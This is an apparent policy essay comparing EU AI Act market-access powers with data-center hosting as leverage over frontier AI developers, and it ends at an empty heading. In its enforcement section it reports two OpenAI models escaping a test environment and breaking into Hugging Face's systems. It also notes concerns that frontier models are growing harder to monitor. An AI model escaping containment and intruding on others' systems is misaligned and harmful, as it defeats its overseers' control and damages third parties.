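# Market Access Regulation and Data-Center Hosting as Leverage over Frontier AI Developers

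## Two ways a state can bind a foreign AI developer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these frontier developers are American, so a government elsewhere that wants a say in how models behave or are tested has to deal with a foreign company. It has two main ways to do this. It can regulate anyone who sells to its people, as the European Union's AI Act does. Or it can set conditions on developers that want to build or use data centers on its soil, since they need these warehouses of specialized chips to make and run models.

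A US company could train a model in Texas, run it in the United Arab Emirates and sell it in Belgium. OpenAI already comes close to this. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025. The first 200 megawatts of its Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi are almost ready, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. Belgium is on OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories*, the list of places where it sells programmers access to its models.

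The Emirates can make demands because they are the host state, the country where the machines are located. They can withhold a permit or a grid connection, send inspectors and, in the extreme case, shut the site down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a host can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and enforce rules about where data is kept.

Belgium, which has no machine to inspect, can set terms for the sale, in practice through the EU. It can require the company to document how it trained the model, test it for safety and report accidents. If the company refuses, Belgium can impose fines and eventually a ban. The justification is that the product reaches people in Belgium, but the terms can also cover what the company did in Texas.

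### Training, inference and who holds the machines

A company can develop an AI model in one country and run it in another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. Training the model on vast amounts of data takes more computing than any other step of development. It produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that the company can copy to other data centers and run there for customers. Running the finished model is called inference. Training compute is the computing capacity used to create and improve models, and inference compute is the capacity used to answer users.

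Training and inference need different sites. Training requires thousands of chips to work together over very fast links, which favors a few enormous clusters that take years to build. Inference can be spread over many smaller clusters. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, which draws on CNBC's reporting from September 2026, both companies were looking for existing sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, and Anthropic was exploring deals in the UK and the Nordic countries. By comparison, Anthropic's agreement for a single development in West Virginia covers about 460 megawatts. A developer can therefore replace a host state's single 25-megawatt inference site far more easily than a training campus.

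Developers often rent time on machines in a data center where one company may own the chips and another may run the building. The research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, reports in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google is both a developer and an owner. Anthropic relied entirely on cloud providers until it began hiring for data center contracts in Europe and Australia, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. A host state's conditions will therefore usually apply to an operator first and reach the developer through its contract.

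A developer can sell AI services in a country without running any machines there. A customer sends a query over the internet, and the answer comes back from wherever there is capacity. The default setting in Anthropic's developer guide, *Data residency*, lets inference run in any available geography. The only other option is to keep it in the United States, for a 10% surcharge on current models. OpenAI's list of supported places includes Andorra and Belize, which are unlikely sites for a frontier AI cluster.

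There are exceptions, and they link the two kinds of leverage. Some countries' privacy and data laws require certain work to run inside the country, so a developer that wants those customers needs servers there, either its own or a cloud company's. In that situation the data center is there because of the size of the market, so it is not an independent source of power. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, rates the technology for confining inference to one jurisdiction as deployable now. Distance may also come to matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay between a user and a faraway server is insignificant for most present uses of AI, but expect it to be significant for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation.

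### Territory, effects and nationality

A state needs a legal basis to give orders to a foreign company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main ones, following a standard American restatement of foreign relations law. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct inside its borders, and it easily covers data centers because they have a physical location. Data centers also suit enforcement. Sastry and colleagues point out that officials can detect a large cluster by its size and power use, and that whoever controls the hardware can deny a user access to it. Neither method works on model weights that someone has already copied.

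The same principle extends to conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside the country, so a customer's government can claim jurisdiction over training done on another continent. A rule about sales has a stronger legal basis than a claim based on effects alone, because the sale itself happens partly at home. But the more the rule governs what happens in the developer's laboratory, the more it relies on effects. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, which Richardson and colleagues say depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. A country where the developer has customers but no staff or property may struggle to collect a fine, though it can still try to stop the sales.

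The government of the country where a developer is incorporated and run can also regulate it, wherever it acts, under the nationality principle. For most frontier developers, that is the US government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the company refused to withdraw Fable 5 over a security flaw. The order barred foreign users, and Anthropic took both models off the market entirely, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article based on POLITICO's reporting. Access to Belgium's customers or the Emirates' data centers would have given those states little leverage against that order.

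The United States also has leverage over the hardware. *Beyond Training* cites Hawkins and colleagues, who distinguish three levels of sovereignty over compute: the location of the machines, the nationality of the compute provider, and the nationality of the chip vendor. A host state may have only the first. Since 16 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

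### What each side loses if the other refuses

Legal authority determines what a state may demand, but whether the state gets it depends on leverage. Leverage depends on each side's outside option, meaning what that side can do if there is no agreement. A developer with a second site almost as good as the first can refuse most conditions, while a host state with other investors waiting can insist on them.

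A developer that gives up a data center site loses the difference in value between that site and the next best one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, the site is worth roughly $10 billion over its twelve-year life, and each year of delay reduces that value by about $550 million. The same site is worth about 3.5% more in the Emirates, mostly because projects there start sooner. In the model, a company choosing between the two would therefore accept Emirati conditions costing up to about $350 million and would otherwise build in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and their baseline leaves out the war with Iran. In a scenario where the war causes a six-month delay, the site is worth slightly less in the Emirates than in the United States.

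A delay in the United States does not raise the Emirates' price by the full cost of the delay, because other countries are competing too. If the American delay is one year, Finland, Canada and India all rank above the United States, so one of them becomes the developer's next-best choice.

If talks fail, the host also loses construction spending, some jobs, tax revenue, and perhaps better access to computing for its own firms.

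In a dispute over market access, the developer loses the revenue from that country's customers and cannot replace it by selling elsewhere. The country's people and firms lose the model and have to use a rival's. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in a data center's steady revenue adds about 8.5% to its value, more than twice the Emirates' location advantage. This figure applies to a data center's owner, not a developer, so it is only rough evidence here, but it suggests that a modest change in demand can outweigh a good site.

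Developers do pause or drop data-center projects when they can build elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that by April 2026 OpenAI had paused a project in the UK because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. Meanwhile, the company said it had reached its target of 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States years early. The article mentions no dispute over how OpenAI trains or tests its models, so the episode shows only that the company was able to walk away.

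Building data centers in the United States may be getting harder. Several candidates who campaigned for moratoriums on data centers won in the midterm elections of November 2026, and Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned US sites. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic mentions looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks." But the US government may block that option. On 20 November, President Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centers outside the country. The Vanguard USA notes that the White House did not explain how he would do this, and it is unclear whether a ban would cover a developer that rents from a foreign owner.

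Bargains over data centers are also hard to interpret because a host may win a good deal on the site and nothing on the model. After the midterms, OpenAI published a set of promises to American communities. The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres* lists them: residents will not pay for the data centers' electricity, the company will disclose noise, water and energy use, and it will set local hiring goals. These are real concessions, but they all concern the building and its neighbors, so they are not evidence that hosts can change how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases its models.

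### Where the computing power is

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to figures cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI's data for that month gives the same US share and puts China second, with 15%. The European Union had less than 5% in 2025. Some sizable economies, including Australia, Italy and South Korea, had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation.

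Those figures are old for such a fast-growing industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If the installed stock has grown at that pace, it is now roughly four times what it was in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, dated October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The American share seems to have held up through the growth. The difference between 75% and 72% is not evidence of a decline, since one method counts known clusters and the other tracks chips.

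China's share is the least certain figure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025. A cluster's location also doesn't show who benefits from it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), its owner may be foreign and its users may reach it through the cloud from anywhere.

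These figures are enough to sort countries roughly by market size and hosted AI capacity. For small countries, "large" capacity means large relative to the economy. The full gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE would equal only a tenth of the capacity OpenAI counts in the United States.

| | Small hosted capacity | Large hosted capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Large market** | European Union, Japan | United States, China |
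| **Small market** | Albania, Belize | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia |

Malaysia's placement is based partly on planned data centers. Amazon and Microsoft have opened or announced cloud regions there, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), and Alphabet announced a $15 billion data center program in November 2026. The United States and China are of limited use for the comparison because each is the home government of its own developers and can command them without bargaining over data-center sites or market access.

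The question is whether hosting data centers gives a state bargaining power over frontier AI developers beyond what its market size provides. The EU can show how much a state obtains with many customers and few data centers. Comparing the Emirates with Belize is more informative, since both have small markets but only the Emirates has the data centers. If the Emirates can get a developer to change its models in a way that Belize cannot, and the data centers are the reason, then hosting is a separate source of bargaining power.

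## The case for market access: the EU AI Act

The European Union hosts very little of the world's AI computing power. Yet since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to demand access to the weights of a frontier developer's model because the developer sells in Europe. The view that market size matters most rests mainly on the fact that a developer can build its data center in another country but has no substitute for the EU's roughly 450 million residents.

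The EU's large population gives it leverage over a company in California only if EU rules apply to that company and the company expects a loss from ignoring them.

### Whom the Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is established in the EU. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has another company develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. None of these definitions depends on where the chips are. A company that trains a model in Texas and runs it in the Emirates is subject to the Act if it sells the model in Belgium.

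According to the European Commission, the duties apply even when a developer builds its model into an AI system, such as a chatbot, instead of selling the model itself. They also apply when it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear whether the duties cover models that a developer never sells in the EU.

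The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model is loose. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be something other firms can build into their own products. As a working rule, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

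Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model to the class by decision.

That threshold is low for a frontier developer. If 10,000 chips each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, together they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. At the same rate, the estimated 100,000 chips at OpenAI's Abilene site would pass it in about three days. By May 2026 the Commission was reviewing the threshold, which it can change without a new law.

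### What developers have to do

*Article 53* generally requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. Providers must also inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The copyright policy must respect rights holders' decisions to reserve their works from automated copying. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license, and publishes its weights and design, doesn't have to write the documentation or inform the firms that build on the model, unless it carries systemic risk.

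The Act regulates sales in the EU, but its copyright duty may also cover training done elsewhere. *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, cites recital 106, under which the duty applies wherever training takes place. A recital explains a law's purpose and isn't binding by itself, so a developer could contest this reading in court. If the reading holds, EU law affects which books a company may use to train a model in Texas.

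Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models have further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" with adequate cybersecurity.

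The security duty lets EU regulators question a developer about a data center in Abu Dhabi, even if the EU hosts none of the developer's data centers. It doesn't let them enter the building, which Emirati officials could do.

Article 55 sets no minimum score for a model and no level of risk that would rule out a release. Words such as "adequate" leave a lot to interpretation, and the main guide to them is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act until formal standards exist.

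*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign and, like any company outside the Code, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. The signatures are good evidence that most leading developers intend to keep selling in Europe under the Act, but weaker evidence that the Act has changed how anyone trains or tests a model, since a company may have signed up to things it was already doing.

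A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. William Fry sees this as a guarantee that someone within EU jurisdiction is always accountable. This is partly right, because the Commission gets a person it can question, but it fines the provider, and the representative's office may hold few assets worth seizing.

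### From a request for information to a ban

The Commission can begin by requesting documents or any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission sends the request.

If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can request access to the model through its API or request the source code.

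*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, goes much further. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators did. With those logs, a developer could see which questions the evaluators had asked and prepare the model for them next time.

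After an evaluation, the Commission may request under *Article 93* that a provider come into compliance, reduce a risk that the evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or refusing a corrective measure, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then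 cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can order interim measures before this process ends if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can do so on a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market.

The power to exclude a developer is incomplete. Outside an emergency, a developer that refused an Article 93 "request" to withdraw a model would first face another fine, which is the listed penalty. The interim measures are orders, but neither text explains how to stop a company that keeps answering European queries from servers abroad. A large company with European business customers would probably obey, because those customers have their own lawyers and won't want to buy an illegal product. A company whose users are mostly individuals paying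 by card might be harder to shut out.

### What refusal would cost

A hypothetical developer with worldwide turnover of $60 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.8 billion. Exclusion from the EU would cost it $12 billion of sales a year, almost seven times as much.

Sales aren't profit, so the true loss from exclusion would be smaller. If the developer spends half of its sales revenue on running the model for its customers, it would lose $6 billion a year, which is still more than three times the maximum fine.

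Now suppose the Commission demands changes that would cost the developer $3 billion. The developer would do better to pay a single fine and change nothing if that were the only penalty, but it would do better to comply if it faced a believable threat of exclusion from the market. The EU's ability to win expensive concessions therefore depends mainly on its power to close the market, and the wording of that power is uncertain.

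The leverage a country gains from a fine on worldwide turnover depends on the size of its market. Suppose Belgium, accounting for 1% of the developer's sales, or $600 million, left the EU's system and passed the same law alone. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would equal three years of Belgian sales. A developer that expected such a fine would leave Belgium, which would then have to collect the money from a company with no business there. A 3% fine exceeds a full year's local sales in any country that supplies less than 3% of turnover. Within the EU, Belgium shares in the threat of exclusion from a market worth $12 billion a year to the developer.

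These sums cover only the developer's side. European firms and users would also lose access to the model, so the Commission would be more reluctant to exclude it.

### The Brussels effect

The EU would gain more if a developer that followed its rules to keep European customers also followed them everywhere else. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels effect in 2012 and set it out at length in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The effect is *de facto* when companies adopt the EU's standard worldwide because one standard is cheaper than two, and *de jure* when other governments copy the EU's law.

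Bradford gives five conditions for the *de facto* effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. The rules must apply to something "inelastic", meaning it can't easily move to escape them. The company's product or production must also be hard to divide between markets.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this framework to AI in detail in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's planned rules. They thought the *de facto* form especially likely for large US technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. However, they worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so their framework applies to frontier models better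 than their forecast does.

The EU has a large market, and the clearest advantage of consumer rules over hosting conditions is that their target is inelastic. Consumers don't leave the EU to get a less regulated chatbot. Capital is much more mobile, so under Bradford's theory, rules that target it should have less effect abroad. A planned data center is capital, though it is very hard to move once built. The Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems when the output is used in the EU, so a bank can't escape it just by running its queries through an office in London.

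Enforcement capacity is more doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office has 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The numbers probably reflect different ways of counting the same office, and either way a few dozen people have to check the work of several of the world's richest technology companies.

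The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and can appoint outside experts. Companies that build on a frontier developer's model can also send the Commission information through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies use the models every day and may notice a breach before an official does, but those that depend on the developer have reasons not to report it.

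The Act gives the Commission strong powers of inspection but sets no fixed limit on risk, so its strictness will depend on what the AI Office accepts as adequate.

### Whether a developer can make a separate EU version

A developer will use one version of its product everywhere if following the EU's rule outside the EU costs less than maintaining a second version. Siegmann and Anderljung describe this choice as a fork in the production process. The earlier the EU version has to branch off, the more it costs to maintain.

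Suppose one rule requires the invented developer to leave certain books out of its training data. Leaving them out makes the model slightly worse and costs $300 million in sales outside Europe, but training a second model for Europe without those books would cost $2 billion, so the developer will leave the books out for everyone. Suppose another rule requires the model to refuse certain requests. Applying that rule worldwide would also cost $300 million in sales, but a filter for European users would cost $5 million, so the developer will add the filter and the rule won't affect users elsewhere.

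The Act contains requirements of both kinds.

| Requirement or response | Stage of production | How easily the developer can limit it to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright rules on training data | Before and during training | With great difficulty, since it would need a second trained model |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Mostly on the trained model | Not in any useful way, since the same model goes on sale elsewhere |
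| Security of the weights | Every site that holds a copy | With difficulty, since a thief needs only one copy |
| Filters and refusals | After training, or as the model answers | Easily |
| Documents and incident reports | Company offices | Easily, though they describe the shared model |
| A later release date | Launch | Easily, at the price of lost sales |

The rules on training data, testing and security therefore have a good chance of affecting the model everyone uses. Security is perhaps the clearest case, because protecting the weights in Frankfurt achieves little if a thief can steal an identical copy from a server in Texas.

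Testing is less simple than the table suggests, because its findings can apply worldwide even when the fix is local. If EU-mandated tests show that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the developer learns this about the version it sells in every country, but it could still fix the problem with a filter that works only in Europe. It might not want to defend that choice after an attack in Chicago, but its concern would be American liability and public opinion rather than access to the European market.

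Splitting the service by region is technically routine. Developers already know where many of their customers are, and Anthropic lets customers confine inference to the United States. Withholding a model from the EU altogether also takes almost no engineering. On balance, developers can make the same model behave differently in the EU at little cost, but a separate EU model is expensive. The Brussels effect should thus be strong for rules on how developers make and protect a model, and weak for rules on what its outputs to users may contain.

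There isn't yet much evidence on whether this is happening. The high-risk systems that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most promising are a poor test so far, because some of the relevant duties haven't begun. Certain users of these systems, for example, won't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until December 2027. William Fry's guide says only that the Act could become a *de facto* global standard. The fact that companies have signed the Code is consistent with the theory, but a company can sign it for its European business without changing anything elsewhere.

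The US government has not followed the EU's lead either. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes a Financial Times report from November 2026 that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI pact after failing to win over President Trump. The EU would have less need of a pact if the Act were already setting the rules for frontier AI worldwide, though cross-border incidents would still be a good reason to want one.

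### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to investigate, require corrections and fine providers took effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the incident.

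The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

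The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The companies had to produce the summaries and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules. These requests suggest that many providers ignored a public duty that was fairly easy to meet during the year without enforcement, which is evidence against the idea that companies obey the Act simply because it exists. The evidence is weaker for the leading developers, since it's unclear how many of them were in this group.

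In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about safety incidents, according to an article in Rapporteur that Uuk summarizes. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions concern matters central to how a developer runs its laboratory. A small country without a comparable market could ask the same questions, but it could not threaten a comparable penalty.

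As of 24 November 2026, the November questions were the latest reported step, and the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation of a model, a corrective measure or a fine under these rules. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to follow up with its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

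### Whether unused powers give leverage

The absence of fines does not show whether the Commission has leverage, because there could be none either if the threat worked perfectly or if nobody took it seriously. A critic could argue that the Commission has no leverage because it has only asked questions and has never used its power to fine. The usual answer is that developers who expect to lose if they refuse will comply early, so an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

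The answer is sound, but it works better for demands that cost less to meet. Suppose the invented developer cares only about money and fears only the maximum fine of $1.8 billion. It should comply with a demand that costs $90 million as long as it thinks the chance of that fine is above 5%, but for a demand that costs $900 million, the chance has to be above 50%. An untested regulator can probably persuade a company that the risk is above 5%. To persuade it that the risk is above 50%, the regulator would need a record of imposing large fines or a very public commitment to do so.

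This fits what has happened fairly well. Signing the Code and answering questions burdens a developer much less than losing the European market would. Nobody has yet seen the Commission demand something that would seriously hurt a frontier developer, such as withdrawing its best model, so we can't tell from the record whether the EU could get it.

Developers have some reason to take the Commission seriously, because it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on large online platforms. But Trump responded by warning that the EU would pay "a very big price", and the prospect of American retaliation could make the Commission more careful about fining an AI developer.

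Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission that the regime's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances." Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. That period runs until early February 2027. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers may be the first test. If they are incomplete, the Commission will have to decide whether to demand access to the models. It has a few dozen staff to examine them, and the US government would likely object.

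## The case for hosting as a separate source of leverage

Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so a frontier developer would lose far less by leaving it than by leaving the EU. But it has empty land, strong sunshine and a close alliance with the United States, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made deals for data-center capacity there. Australia should therefore be a good test of whether hosting can give a country leverage that its market can't.

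Janet Egan makes the fullest argument that hosting can be a separate source of leverage. She helps run the technology and national security program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and used to work on supply chains for the Australian government. In August 2026 she defended the idea against the podcaster Joseph Walker's objections in an interview, *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (Walker, 2026).

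Egan thinks Australia could write excellent AI rules that had no effect on the technology, because its population is too small for a Brussels effect. If computing stays scarce, developers may not see Australia as a market they have to serve. They cooperate with Australian officials and with the country's new AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Egan thinks this is because they hope to build data centers in Australia, and she expects their attention to fade if they build elsewhere.

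*Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, The Strategist, 2026) makes a similar case but concedes that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia." This is odd in an argument about leverage, but the argument can still hold if the developer's next-best site is clearly worse.

### Why a training site is harder to replace

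According to Egan, how much worse the next-best site is depends on what the developer uses it for. Training needs a few very large clusters, so a developer that runs out of room at home has to pick one or two countries for training, but it can spread inference over dozens. Outside estimates, which the companies haven't confirmed, put training and research at between a third and a half of a developer's computing budget, so the choice of country affects a large part of its business.

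The power supply then makes it harder for the developer to move to another country. Egan imagines a developer that wants 5 to 10 gigawatts of training capacity soon after choosing a country. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Power plants on that scale take time to build, and once they exist, expanding the same cluster is more attractive than starting again in another country.

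The developer also has to need a foreign site. Egan points to moratoriums on data centers in the United States as a reason it might. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), a study for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Hannah Merchant adds that getting a grid connection for a new data center in Virginia takes four to seven years.

An inference host is in a weaker position because it has many more competitors. By Merchant's count, large American cloud companies had disclosed commitments of about $36.2 billion in India, $18.1 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia, and were also building on a large scale in four Southeast Asian countries. The researcher Anton Leicht has preferred to trade inference capacity for access to models, because he thinks access matters more than where they were trained. According to Egan, Leicht has lately become more interested in training.

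Egan herself mentions that a developer could avoid this leverage by moving inference abroad and keeping training in the United States. Suppose a developer has 10 gigawatts in the United States and uses 4 of them for training. Moving half of its inference to other countries would free 3 gigawatts, leaving 7 for training. In practice it would gain less, because the freed sites may be far apart and the chips for training and inference are becoming different. Still, the easier inference is to move, the less a developer needs a foreign training site, so this mobility weakens the leverage of training hosts as well as inference hosts.

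Australia also has rivals as a host. Japan already lets developers train on copyrighted works, and Egan has heard that it may soon bring back up to 11 gigawatts of nuclear power. Australia and Canada would both have to change their copyright laws to allow such training. A new data center takes about 33 months to get power in Australia, compared with 24 in the United States and 22.5 in the Emirates, according to estimates from the Carnegie study that Walker cites in a second interview, *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* (Walker, 2026). Egan accepts that Australia first has to prove it can build quickly. In August she thought it had "a month or months, rather than a year" before developers committed elsewhere.

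### How much compute would be enough

Some people have told Egan that Australia could realistically have aimed for 20 to 30% of the world's computing power. Walker doubts it could get close to this. He assumes the world will have at least 100 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, at least half in the United States. Australia would then need 20 to 30 gigawatts, or about half of everything outside the United States. It has about 1.5 gigawatts of data centers today, including those used for ordinary computing.

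Egan didn't set that target and doesn't defend it. She thinks a much smaller amount would be enough, half the training compute of one leading developer such as Anthropic, though she would like half of OpenAI's as well. Walker cites estimates that OpenAI will have about 6 gigawatts for training in 2027, so half would be 3 gigawatts, or 3% of his world total for 2030. Egan guesses that a maximally ambitious Australia could build 6 gigawatts in two or three years, though she expects some people to laugh at that figure.

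Her measure reflects bargaining leverage better than a share of the world total does, because a developer deciding whether to accept a demand cares about what it would lose. Losing half of its training capacity would be disastrous even if the site were a small part of the world's supply.

But a host's share of a fast-growing developer's training capacity is hard to maintain. If OpenAI doubled its capacity in the following year and built all the new capacity elsewhere, the host's 3 gigawatts would fall from half of the total to a quarter. The host also gains leverage only over the developer that trains there. That developer's rivals would not face the host's conditions, so it would resist any demand that slowed it down relative to them.

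Walker also compares a compute host with countries that supply AI hardware. The Netherlands has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan makes at least 80% of advanced chips by his estimate. Egan replies that a training site is harder to replace than chips or memory, because the developer is paying for so much power and equipment in one place. This seems too strong, since a developer can look for land and power in Canada but has no other source for the Dutch machines. She argues more convincingly that a host doesn't need a monopoly, because it only has to be one company's second training hub.

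### What a host could ask for

Egan would ask developers for three things: access to their models, a share of their computing power, and information.

Access means a guarantee that Australians can use the newest models. The US order in June 2026 that barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models showed that Australians could lose access overnight. Developers also choose to limit who can use their models. Merchant notes that Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms, and gave Australian organizations access only later.

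The share of computing power would go to Australian researchers outside the companies, for work of public benefit. Egan thinks a very small share would be enough. She fears that rising prices will otherwise shut these researchers out. She points to the National AI Research Resource, a US pilot program in which the government pays for researchers' access to computing power.

Developers would share incident reports and work closely with the AI Safety Institute, including on testing. Egan wants the reports to cover unreleased internal models, which she describes as the most capable and the least safeguarded. This demand stands out because it is unclear whether the EU's duties cover a model that nobody sells in Europe.

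Some of these demands would burden a developer much more than others. Guaranteed access would be a small concession, since the developer wants Australian customers anyway. Setting aside 2% of a 3-gigawatt site would take 60 megawatts away from the developer's own work. Reports on internal models could reveal commercial secrets and embarrassing accidents. Egan also mentions binding standards for developers, but she doesn't say what they would contain, and she doesn't propose letting a host stop a training run or delay a release.

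The value of this access depends on how far the best American models stay ahead. Egan says she would reconsider its importance if progress stalled, if thieves could easily copy the models, or if Chinese developers kept pace without learning from American models' outputs. In any of these cases, a host that had traded its site for guaranteed access would have gained something it could get elsewhere. Incident reports would still be valuable because a government would still want to know about accidents.

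### Threatening the developer or befriending it

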